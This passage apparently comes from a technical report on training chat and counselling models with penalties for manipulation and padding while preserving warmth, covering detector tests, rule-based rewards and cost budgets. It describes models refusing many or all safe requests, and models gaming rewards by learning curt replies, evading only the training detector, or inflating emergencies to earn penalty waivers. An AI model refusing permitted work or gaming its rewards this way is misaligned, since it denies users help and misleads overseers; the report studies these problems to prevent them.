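Five of the penalties cover much the same habit, despite the check for overlap, so a reply that lectured the user about breathing could lose reward several times for one fault.

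The penalties on restatement and reassurance are narrow, so they may be less likely to make a model colder than they seem. One restatement penalty applies only when the model spends at least three sentences repeating what the user said. The other penalises elaborate paraphrasing but allows simple reflection. The reassurance penalties cover promises that an exercise won't be a burden and repeated assurances that the user needn't do it perfectly. As worded, none of the four would apply to "That sounds really lonely."

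The reassurance penalties also had little time to affect the model. GLM 5.2 added them near the end, and Baldo and colleagues report that the behaviour disappeared within a few steps, after which the penalties were no longer needed. The experiment therefore provides almost no evidence about the effects of penalising reassurance throughout training.

A penalty on conversational filler seems more likely to make replies stiff. It covers openings such as "Nice" and "Sounds good" because, according to its description, they imitate casual conversation. GLM 5.2 added it at step 47, and it stayed active until the end.

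The two penalties on hedging show that a developer can also use penalties to discourage a sign of coldness. One covers disclaimers before an observation, such as "Tell me if I've got this wrong", and the other covers phrases that soften a question, such as "if you're up for it". Many people would find these hedges considerate, because the first invites the user to disagree and the second lets them decline to answer. They are unlike a cold assistant's legal disclaimers, stock referrals and refusals to give a view, which none of the 20 penalties covers.

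By the end of training, the penalties had clearly changed the model's replies, which matched fewer than two of the 20 descriptions on average, compared with more than four for the model trained without penalties. The penalised model's average reward-model score was only slightly lower, at 0.92 compared with 1.00. The reward model's formula for predicting preferences implies that, when two replies' scores differ by 0.08, a psychologist would prefer the higher-scoring one about 52% of the time.

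The reward model scored the two styles almost equally, so a modest penalty could easily change the model's style. This worked well because the flagged habits were mostly bad. A mistaken flag could remove a sincere expression of concern just as easily if the expression raised the reward score by a similarly small amount.

### A long reply and a short one

Baldo and colleagues print four pairs of replies to the same conversations, one reply from each model at the end of training. In one conversation, a user with a sick grandfather says that all they can do when stressed is pray.

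The model trained without penalties describes prayer as a meaningful way to cope and says the user has been carrying a lot. It mentions the grandfather's health, the uncertainty and something due to happen on Thursday. It then asks whether the user wants to talk about something else or carry on, and ends by saying it is there for them. The penalised model gives a reply about half as long, in which it says it is glad the user has prayer to turn to and asks what they pray for when they think about their grandfather.

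The shorter reply is colder if warmth is measured by the number of sympathetic phrases, because it doesn't acknowledge how much the user is dealing with. But it asks an easy question about the person the user is worried about, while the longer reply repeats what the user already knows and leaves them to choose a topic. The shorter reply is probably better, although a few words about how hard the week must be would improve it. It also invites the user to keep talking, which the model that Judd and colleagues tested rarely did.

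In another, less encouraging pair, a user admits that their irritation with someone got the better of them. The longer reply tells them that this is human, then gives too many suggestions for a family brunch. The shorter one says "Got it" and asks for a brief description of what happened. It is easier to read, but it offers no sympathy to someone who may be ashamed of how they behaved. Four pairs chosen by the researchers can't show which kind of change is more common, and the researchers did not ask people to rate the trained models' replies for warmth.

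### Curt replies after retraining the reward model

In a follow-up experiment, training against wordy replies may have gone too far. Baldo and colleagues tested whether they could remove the reward model's flaws and so make the penalties unnecessary. They built about 15,000 pairs of replies from the earlier training. In each pair, the preferred reply had a high score and matched none of the 20 penalties, while the other matched at least one. They then trained a new reward model on these pairs and the roughly 30,000 examples they had used to train the original.

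The new reward model also had flaws. Without penalties, the benchmark score again rose and then fell. When the researchers ran Dynalize with it, GLM 5.2 wrote its second penalty for fragments such as "Night." that end a conversation without warmth or any acknowledgement of what the user has shared. GLM 5.2 had instructions to report only flaws that the reward model rewarded, so the new model probably gave some of these curt replies above-average scores.

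Nothing similar appears among the 20 original penalties. A likely explanation is that most of those penalties are for unnecessary length, so the new pairs taught the reward model to prefer shorter replies, though the researchers don't test this. If it is right, this is the closest documented case to the problem a biased manipulation penalty might cause. The pairs were meant to discourage padding, but they also taught the reward model to favour replies that showed no care. The standard check did not reveal the problem, because the new reward model predicted psychologists' preferences about as accurately as the old one (78.6% compared with 78.5%).

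Dynalize detected and penalised this problem, and the penalised model again outscored the one trained without penalties. But Dynalize might miss coldness that the penalties themselves cause. GLM 5.2 receives labels based on the reward model's score before any penalty is subtracted, and it is instructed to ignore flaws in lower-scoring replies. If the penalties made the model curt while the reward model still scored fuller replies higher, the curt replies would be labelled as low-scoring. GLM 5.2 would then ignore their curtness, even though the penalties were making such replies more common.

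### How far the result applies to manipulation penalties

Penalising each flagged behaviour can change a model's style without making it a worse counsellor, at least as measured by the benchmark. This counts against the idea that any penalty on conversational style will make an assistant cold, but the conditions in this experiment were unusually favourable.

The reward model had learned from psychologists what good counselling looks like, so leaving out something patients needed would usually have lowered a reply's reward. A general assistant's reward model also scores code, facts and recipes, and may be less sensitive to the difference between a caring reply and a merely correct one. The penalties were also narrow, each describing a flaw that GLM 5.2 had found in the model's own replies. A manipulation detector that checks for an "inappropriate emotional appeal" leaves much more to the judge's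 interpretation. Baldo and colleagues don't report how often their judge wrongly flagged a reply, even with the narrower descriptions.

The biggest gap in the evidence concerns people in crisis, because Pombal and colleagues deliberately left imminent self-harm out of the benchmark. They first tried to include a score for handling a crisis, but it couldn't distinguish between the models, which either gave uniformly safe replies or refused to engage. About half of the simulated patients have severe symptoms of depression or anxiety, but none is meant to be in immediate danger.

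Some of the penalties would fit a crisis badly. The 988 Lifeline has two compulsory questions, about suicidal thoughts and self-harm. If an assistant asked the sleepless man both in one message, the reply would match the penalty for stacked questions, which stayed active until the end of training. Another penalty covers turning to plans for tomorrow when the user is talking about the present, and a judge could apply it to "Please call your doctor in the morning." In a variation where the model wrote several replies per conversation, GLM 5.2 added a penalty for "a formulaic empathy gesture the member did not need", such as thanking the user for their honesty. Such thanks may be padding in an ordinary session, but someone who has just disclosed suicidal thoughts may need to hear "I'm glad you told me."

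Sword Health also has a commercial interest in the result. It developed both the benchmark and the training method, and it sells mental health support that uses its own model. Its *Beyond Prompting* (2026), a marketing page for employers and health plans, argues that general-purpose AI is a clinical liability and cites the benchmark in support. The page also cites an in-house comparison in which psychologists preferred the company's model to a general-purpose one, but it reports the result inconsistently. It gives a 67% preference rate, which means that psychologists chose the company's model about twice as often as the other, and it also says they preferred it "67% more often", which means about 1.7 times as often.

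None of this makes the Dynalize results wrong, and the benchmark's code, prompts and human ratings are public. But the counselling conversations are private and the reward model is proprietary, so outsiders can't repeat the main experiment exactly. They could more easily repeat the short-story experiment, which used public prompts and a public reward model. Penalties raised the score in that experiment from 56.0 to 60.8 out of 100 at the end of training, but this doesn't show how the model would treat someone in distress.

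## Designing and testing a penalty that spares sincere warmth

"Manipulative" is vaguer than any of Sword Health's penalties, so a developer who wants to penalise manipulation should first test how the detector treats sincere warmth. This requires careful test cases but no training.

### Matched replies and matched urgency

The basic test uses replies with the same content in different tones. The table shows a set for the man who hasn't slept for three days.

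| | Warm wording | Neutral wording |
|---|---|---|
| Sound advice | "I'm so sorry. Please call your doctor about this in the morning." | "Call your doctor about this in the morning." |
| Manipulation | "I'm so sorry. Nobody else will understand this, so please upgrade tonight." | "Nobody else will understand this. Upgrade tonight." |

A good detector flags both manipulative replies and neither piece of advice. If it flags the warm advice more often than the neutral advice, that gap will push the model toward coldness. A detector that misses manipulation in a flat tone would train the model to manipulate people in that tone.

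To test urgency, the developer keeps the reply the same and changes the conversation. "Please don't wait. Do it tonight" is good advice to a man with chest pain who is wondering whether to go to hospital, but manipulative to someone considering a subscription that costs the same all year. A detector that reads only the reply will judge both cases the same way and get one of them wrong.

The developer can then put the gap in flag rates into the break-even condition. Suppose the penalty weight λ is 2 and the reward model scores the warm advice 0.3 higher than the neutral advice. If the detector flags 22% of the warm versions and 4% of the neutral ones, the gap of 18 percentage points lowers the average reward for warm replies by 2 × 0.18 = 0.36 relative to neutral ones. This exceeds their 0.3 lead, so neutral replies score higher. If the detector flags only 9% of the warm versions, the gap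 of 5 points lowers it by 0.10, and warm replies still lead by 0.20. The two tones break even at a gap of 15 points, but the developer should aim well below that, because a penalty makes the model somewhat less warm even while warm replies still score higher.

The average gap can be small even when the gap for one kind of conversation is seriously large. Suppose 5% of the test pairs come from crisis conversations, where the gap is 40 points, and the gap elsewhere is 3 points. The average is about 5 points, but a warm reply to someone in crisis loses 0.80. The developer therefore needs a separate figure for each kind of conversation, and each figure requires many pairs. With 100 pairs, a gap of 5 points has a margin of error of about 5 points, so the true gap could be zero. With 400 pairs, the margin is about 2.5 points.

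Because the replies come in pairs, the appropriate test is McNemar's, which uses only the pairs whose verdicts differ. Ibrahim and colleagues used it to compare their original and warm models on the same questions.

### Making the pairs fair

A language model can write the neutral versions, but it tends to change more than the tone. In *RATE*, Reber, Richardson and colleagues (2024) showed how this can mislead researchers. They added typos to film reviews that began with a vowel, then had GPT-4o rewrite the reviews to begin with a consonant. GPT-4o also corrected the typos. One review's reward rose from −7.6 to −5.6, which made it look as if the reward model penalized opening vowels.

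Their remedy is to rewrite each text twice. GPT-4o rewrote the consonant version to begin with a vowel again, and the researchers compared the two rewrites. Neither had typos, both scored −5.6, and across the whole set the false effect nearly disappeared. In a warmth test, the developer would rewrite a warm reply to be neutral, rewrite that version to be warm again, and compare the detector's outputs for the two rewrites. Rewriting 25,000 reviews twice cost Reber and colleagues about $60.

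The method assumes that the unwanted changes are much the same in both directions, which may not hold for warmth. Adding sympathy usually makes a reply longer and removing it makes the reply shorter, so a detector that reacts to length could appear to react to warmth. Comparing the lengths of the versions is a useful check. *Critical or Compliant?* (2025) varied how confident a model's explanations sounded and found that the versions differed by only 1.5 tokens (words or parts of words) on average. For warmth, people should also confirm that one version sounds warmer, because automatic judges are unreliable on pairs of similar length.

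A developer could also count how often subtracting the penalty puts a detached reply ahead of a warm and accurate one. *DynaCF* (2026), a method for finding reward models that rely on surface style, uses a similar test. It removes features such as tone from the better of two replies and counts how often that reply then loses to the worse one.

If the detector fails, the same pairs can help repair it. *Robust Reward Modeling via Causal Rubrics* (2025) trains reward models on rewritten answers that change one quality and leave the rest as close to the original as possible. For a manipulation detector, the developer could add all four kinds of reply in the table above to the training data, with both pieces of advice labelled harmless, so that tone no longer predicts the label. Some pairs by a different writer should be kept out of the training data to test whether the detector has learned to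 recognise the rewriting model's habits instead of manipulation.

Correcting biases in a reward model can introduce new ones. Reber and colleagues tested a reward model whose developers had tried to correct several biases in an earlier one, including a preference for length. The newer model had improved less than a simple comparison suggested, and it may have started to penalise complexity. They also caution that a bias in a reward doesn't show exactly how a model trained on that reward will behave, so training still needs monitoring even after a reward passes these tests.

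### Defining manipulation without relying on tone

A detector is more likely to pass if its instructions don't mention emotional language at all. They could instead ask three questions, based on the definition of manipulation as influence that bypasses a person's judgement:

- Does the reply use a false or misleading claim to sway the user?
- Does it exploit a weakness, such as loneliness or fear, to get the user to do something that isn't in their interest?
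- Does it discourage the user from checking the claim, thinking it over or asking someone else?

"Please call your doctor in the morning" passes all three tests, while "Nobody else will understand this. Upgrade tonight" fails them all, even though it contains no warmth.

Each question has drawbacks. To recognise a false claim, the judge needs the facts, such as whether an offer really ends tonight. To recognise exploitation, it has to estimate what is good for the user. All three questions could miss a reply that misleads by selecting true statements carefully. The first question could also lead the judge to penalise "I'm worried about you" if it treats the phrase as a false claim to have feelings. The developer has to decide whether the phrase is such a claim or an ordinary way of expressing concern, and should state the decision in the instructions.

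Some evidence suggests that people distinguish manipulation from tone. *Emotional Manipulation by AI Companions* (2025) compared people's reactions to several manipulative tactics and a control message. How manipulative a message seemed helped explain whether people thought the company deserved to be sued, but its politeness and sentiment did not do so consistently. Politeness did affect judgments of whether the company was liable for most tactics, but perceived manipulation had at least twice the effect. This kind of analysis can't prove what caused the reactions, but it suggests that labellers can judge manipulation separately from niceness.

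Complaints would be a poor substitute for labels. People recognised the message that played on their fear of missing out as more manipulative than the control, but their other reactions did not differ significantly.

Asking labellers separate questions may also make the labels more consistent. In *Safe RLHF* (Dai, Pan and colleagues, 2023), crowdworkers compared replies separately for helpfulness and harmlessness. They agreed with one another 69% of the time on helpfulness and 67% on harmlessness, compared with 62% when they gave a single overall preference. A developer could similarly ask "Is this manipulative?" and "Is this warm?" and then check whether the detector's errors correlate with the answers to the second question.

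### Context, human review and measurement without training

The three questions are hard to answer from a single reply. OpenAI notes in *ChatGPT recognize context in sensitive conversations* that signs of risk can be subtle and spread over many messages. The same is true of manipulation, so the judge should normally receive the whole conversation.

This takes more computation as conversations grow. In a conversation with 50 user messages and 50 replies, a judge that checks each reply alongside everything before it processes 2,550 messages in total, compared with 100 for a judge that receives only the latest message and reply. Summarizing the earlier conversation would reduce the processing. OpenAI uses safety summaries to help ChatGPT respond, and in everyday chats, users had no meaningful preference between replies produced with and without them. But if a manipulation judge received a summary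 that omitted the user's chest pain, justified urgency would look invented.

People could probably review only some of the flags. The main Dynalize run involved about 100,000 replies, and the example detector from the start of this report would flag roughly 6,000 of them. Reviewing those at two minutes each would take 200 hours. The developer could instead penalise only replies flagged with high confidence, and use people's verdicts on the uncertain cases to improve the detector before the next run.

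Some manipulation would then go unpenalised. The arrangement also misses cases where the detector is confident but wrong, so reviewers also need to check a random sample of confident flags, with extra cases from warm replies. Reviewers also make mistakes. In *Rule Based Rewards for Language Model Safety*, Mu, Helyar and colleagues (2024) found that some annotators favoured replies about self-harm that gave an American helpline number, which would not have helped users in other countries.

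The most cautious choice is to use the detector only to measure manipulation, not to train the model. The model then gets no reward for avoiding flags, so falling flag rates are better evidence that it manipulates less. The developer can investigate the flagged conversations and fix whatever in the training caused the behavior. This is slower than a penalty and may leave users exposed to manipulation in the meantime. It suits a detector that fails the matched tests, but a developer might reasonably include one that passes in the reward.

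### Rewarding care as well as penalising harm

A penalty gives the model no credit for kindness, but the rule-based rewards that Mu and colleagues developed at OpenAI can both penalize and give credit. Their paper is now fairly old, but it gives unusually full details of how to combine rules with a reward model.

The researchers broke their policy into simple statements about a reply, such as "contains a short apology" or "uses judgmental language". A language model estimated the probability that each statement was true, and the training code added the weighted results to the usual score:

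total reward = reward-model score + (weight 1 × probability 1) + (weight 2 × probability 2) + …

Undesirable features tend to get negative weights, which act much like a penalty. To avoid choosing the weights by hand, the researchers generated four replies of differing quality to each message, ranked them according to the policy, and fitted the weights so that better replies scored at least one point higher than worse ones wherever possible. The fitting took a few minutes on a laptop.

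For manipulation, a developer could rank a warm and accurate reply first, a neutral one second, a detached one third and a manipulative one last. Weights fitted to this ranking would account for the reward model's existing preferences, whereas a guessed λ would not. Mu and colleagues also tried setting the weights by hand, which generally made the model refuse more safe requests.

In the main human evaluation, the model trained with rules gave unsafe replies to 2.7% of the relevant requests and wrongly refused 3.0% of safe ones. A model trained on human safety labels gave no unsafe replies but refused 15.3% of safe requests. Evaluators judged that none of the test messages called for the gentler refusal that the policy reserved for self-harm, so these results don't show how well the method handles people in distress.

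The rules for self-harm are the most relevant part. They require sympathy, but several of them conflict with the crisis guidance described earlier.

| Feature of the reply | Rule for self-harm | Crisis guidance |
|---|---|---|
| Apology that acknowledges the user's feelings | Required | Show empathy |
| Gentle encouragement to get help | Required | Connect the person with help |
| Urgent language | Better without | Act quickly if danger is imminent |
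| Specific resources | Better without | Give a crisis line |
| Request for information | Undesired | Ask directly about suicide and self-harm |
| Statement that the assistant can't help with the request | Desired | Keep the conversation open |

A model that followed these rules might sound kind but never ask the sleepless man whether he had hurt himself. The preference for refusing makes sense when somebody asks for a suicide method. But the same rules cover a user who says only that he wants to end it all, and OpenAI's *Improving Model Safety Behavior with Rule-Based Rewards* also lists admissions of self-harm. Someone who admits to hurting himself hasn't necessarily asked for anything the assistant needs to refuse.

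Mu and colleagues call the policy a simplified example that doesn't reflect any real one, and OpenAI's methods have since changed. OpenAI's *Helping people when they need it most* describes the "safe completions" used to train GPT-5, which teach the model to be as helpful as it can within safety limits instead of simply refusing. OpenAI reported that GPT-5 gave over 25% fewer poor replies in mental health emergencies than GPT-4o.

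Mu and colleagues encountered a problem that would also matter for a manipulation penalty. At first, their model's replies about self-harm had poor style. Its training had included about four times as many safe requests as self-harm messages, and the style improved once the numbers were roughly equal. A rule that rewards empathy may therefore have little effect if few training examples call for it.

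The other problem came from the human labels. The first model trained on them refused every safe request in the test. Only a third of the safe requests in the training data came with a refusal marked as bad, so the reward model learned to score refusals almost as highly as helpful answers. Safety examples made up just 1% of the reward model's training data. A manipulation detector trained on few harmless warm replies could fail in the same way.

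### When one classifier depends on another

A context-dependent rule, such as one that allows urgency in a crisis, needs a second classifier to recognise the context, and that classifier will make mistakes too. This is a fair objection, but applying one penalty everywhere amounts to using a second classifier that labels every conversation "no crisis".

Even an imperfect crisis classifier could help a lot. In the crisis conversations described earlier, the detector flags warm advice 40 percentage points more often than neutral advice, which lowers the average reward for warm advice by 0.80 relative to neutral advice. Suppose the detector never flags the neutral version, and the training code waives the penalty whenever the classifier recognises a crisis. If the classifier recognises 90% of crises and its errors are unrelated to the detector's, only 4% of the warm replies still lose reward,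 and the average penalty falls to 0.08. In the worst case, the detector flags every warm reply in the 10% of crises that the classifier misses. The average penalty is then 0.20, which is still less than the 0.3 lead in reward that warm replies have before the penalty, though the model could learn to be cold in the kinds of crisis that the classifier misses.

Mu and colleagues' results suggest that 90% is plausible. Their software sorted messages by the kind of reply they needed, and people agreed with 96% of its assignments to the self-harm group. Based on the counts in each group, it seems to have missed roughly one in ten of the messages that people would have put there. But the researchers collected messages relevant to safety, and false alarms would be a bigger problem in ordinary traffic, where crises are rare.

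The judge model's size makes a large difference to its accuracy. The table shows how often four OpenAI models of different sizes correctly judged statements about a reply.

| Statement | Smallest | Small | Medium | Largest |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Apology acknowledges the user's feelings | 41% | 59% | 78% | 98% |
| Gently encourages the user to get help | 75% | 34% | 82% | 88% |
| Uses urgent language | 29% | 72% | 84% | 95% |
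| Average of all statements | 44% | 68% | 75% | 94% |

Better judges reduced wrongful refusals, but the trained model's safety stayed about the same. A developer who measured only safety would therefore not have noticed a poor judge. Similarly, a weak crisis classifier might leave the manipulation figures unchanged and harm only the replies to distressed people.

The waiver should also be narrow. If a crisis cancelled every penalty, the model would lose no reward for telling a suicidal user not to confide in his family. Waiving only the penalties for sympathy and urgency would be safer. The classifier should use only the user's messages, not the reply that the detector is scoring. Otherwise the model could earn waivers by treating ordinary problems as emergencies.

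### Keeping flags within a budget

A penalty with a fixed weight, λ, keeps pushing against flagged wording even after most of the manipulation has gone. Dai and colleagues, at Peking University, proposed adjusting λ during training. They trained one model to score helpfulness and another, the cost model, to score harm. They then trained the assistant to be as helpful as possible while keeping its average harm score within a set limit.

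After each round of updates, the training code changes λ according to how far the average cost is from the budget:

new λ = old λ × e^(α × old λ × (average cost − budget))

Here α sets how quickly λ rises when the average cost is above the budget and falls when it is below. For a manipulation detector, the average cost could be the share of replies it flags. Suppose λ is 2, α is 1 and the budget is 2%. If the detector flags 7% of replies, λ rises to 2 × e^0.1, or about 2.21. If the flag rate then falls to 1%, λ drops to about 2.16.

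Dai and colleagues compared this method with seven fixed weights between 0.01 and 100. Weights of 0.5 or less gave too little protection, and weights of 5 or more reduced helpfulness too much. Weights of 1 and 2 did better, but the adjustable weight did best, according to GPT-4's ratings. Over three rounds of training, which also added new test messages written to provoke harm, the share of harmful replies fell from 53% to 2.5%.

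These results come from single-exchange conversations with a small 2023 model that initially gave harmful replies more than half the time. False positives would matter more for an assistant that rarely manipulates anyone.

The budget limits all flags, including false ones. The illustrative detector flags 20% of harmless warm replies and 1.25% of other harmless ones. If 20% of replies are warm, it will flag 5% of all replies even if the model never manipulates anyone. With a budget of 2%, λ would keep rising until warm replies fell from 20% of the total to 4%. A budget can therefore make a model colder than a modest fixed penalty would.

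The developer should set the budget above the flag rate for harmless replies, which the matched tests can help estimate. But with a poor detector, a budget that high does little to reduce manipulation. If 1% of replies are manipulative, the overall flag rate is 5.85%. With a budget of 5.5%, the model could meet it without losing any warmth by cutting manipulation to about 0.6% of replies. To cut manipulation much further without making the model colder, the developer would need a better detector.

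A second limit could protect warmth directly, for example by requiring a minimum empathy score in conversations with distressed users. The same kind of update could enforce it, but the score would have to be computed automatically during training, and automatic scores are still poor at capturing small differences in tone.

*Safe RLHF-V* (2025) extends this approach to models that also handle images, using the same update rule, while *Certifiable Safe RLHF* (2025) returns to a fixed penalty. *Safe Inference-Time Alignment via Lagrangian Reward Augmentation* (2026) describes other methods that limit more than the average cost, including HC-RLHF, which aims to keep the model within its cost limit with high probability. The paper's own method balances reward against cost as the model writes each reply, without changing the model's parameters. If replies were too cold, a developer could presumably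 relax the limit without retraining the model.

### What to track during training

Whichever method the developer chooses, the flag rate alone can't show whether it is working. At least four measures belong together.

| Measure | How to take it | Warning sign |
|---|---|---|
| Flag rate | Split by tone and type of conversation, and repeat with a detector that played no part in training | Only the training detector's rate falls |
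| Human-rated empathy | People compare replies with those of a copy trained with λ = 0, without knowing which is which | The penalised model loses, especially when users are distressed |
| Crisis-reply quality | Clinicians check short and long conversations for direct questions, suitable urgency, specific help and an invitation to keep talking | The crisis line remains but the rest disappears |
| Factual errors | Ask the same questions plainly, with sadness, with a false belief, and with both | Errors rise only when users are sad or mistaken |

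The second detector is there to catch a model that has only learned to avoid the first. Mu and colleagues acknowledged a similar risk in their work. They used the same rules for training and for some of their tests, so an error in the rules could affect both. As a check, they added human evaluations and other companies' tools. They also found that results varied a lot late in reinforcement learning, so they averaged them across five saved versions of each model.

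Small changes in empathy are hard to detect. Even with 400 comparisons, chance could easily explain any split closer than about 55% to 45%, and the developer would need that many comparisons for distressed users alone. Crisis replies also need to be tested in longer conversations. OpenAI's *Update on mental health related work* mentions new evaluations that simulate extended conversations about mental health.

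The factual questions matter because a developer who notices coldness may add a reward for warmth. The model's empathy ratings could then rise while it starts agreeing with sad users' false claims. Developers still need these questions if they match tone to subject, as Shi and colleagues did.

OpenAI already publishes several safety scores side by side. After the October 2025 update, the share of acceptable replies rose from 27.3% to 92.6% in its mental health test, and from 87.4% to 93.3% for users who expressed an intention to harm themselves. Its extremism score fell from 93.3% to 92.5%, a change that a single overall score could have hidden. As with the emotional reliance test, a model could score well on these tests and still be cold.

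The developer should decide before training how much decline to accept on each measure. A slightly more formal answer about tenancy law may be acceptable if the model becomes less manipulative. If clinicians find that the model has stopped asking suicidal users whether they are safe, the developer should stop the run and repair the detector, however far the flag rate has fallen.
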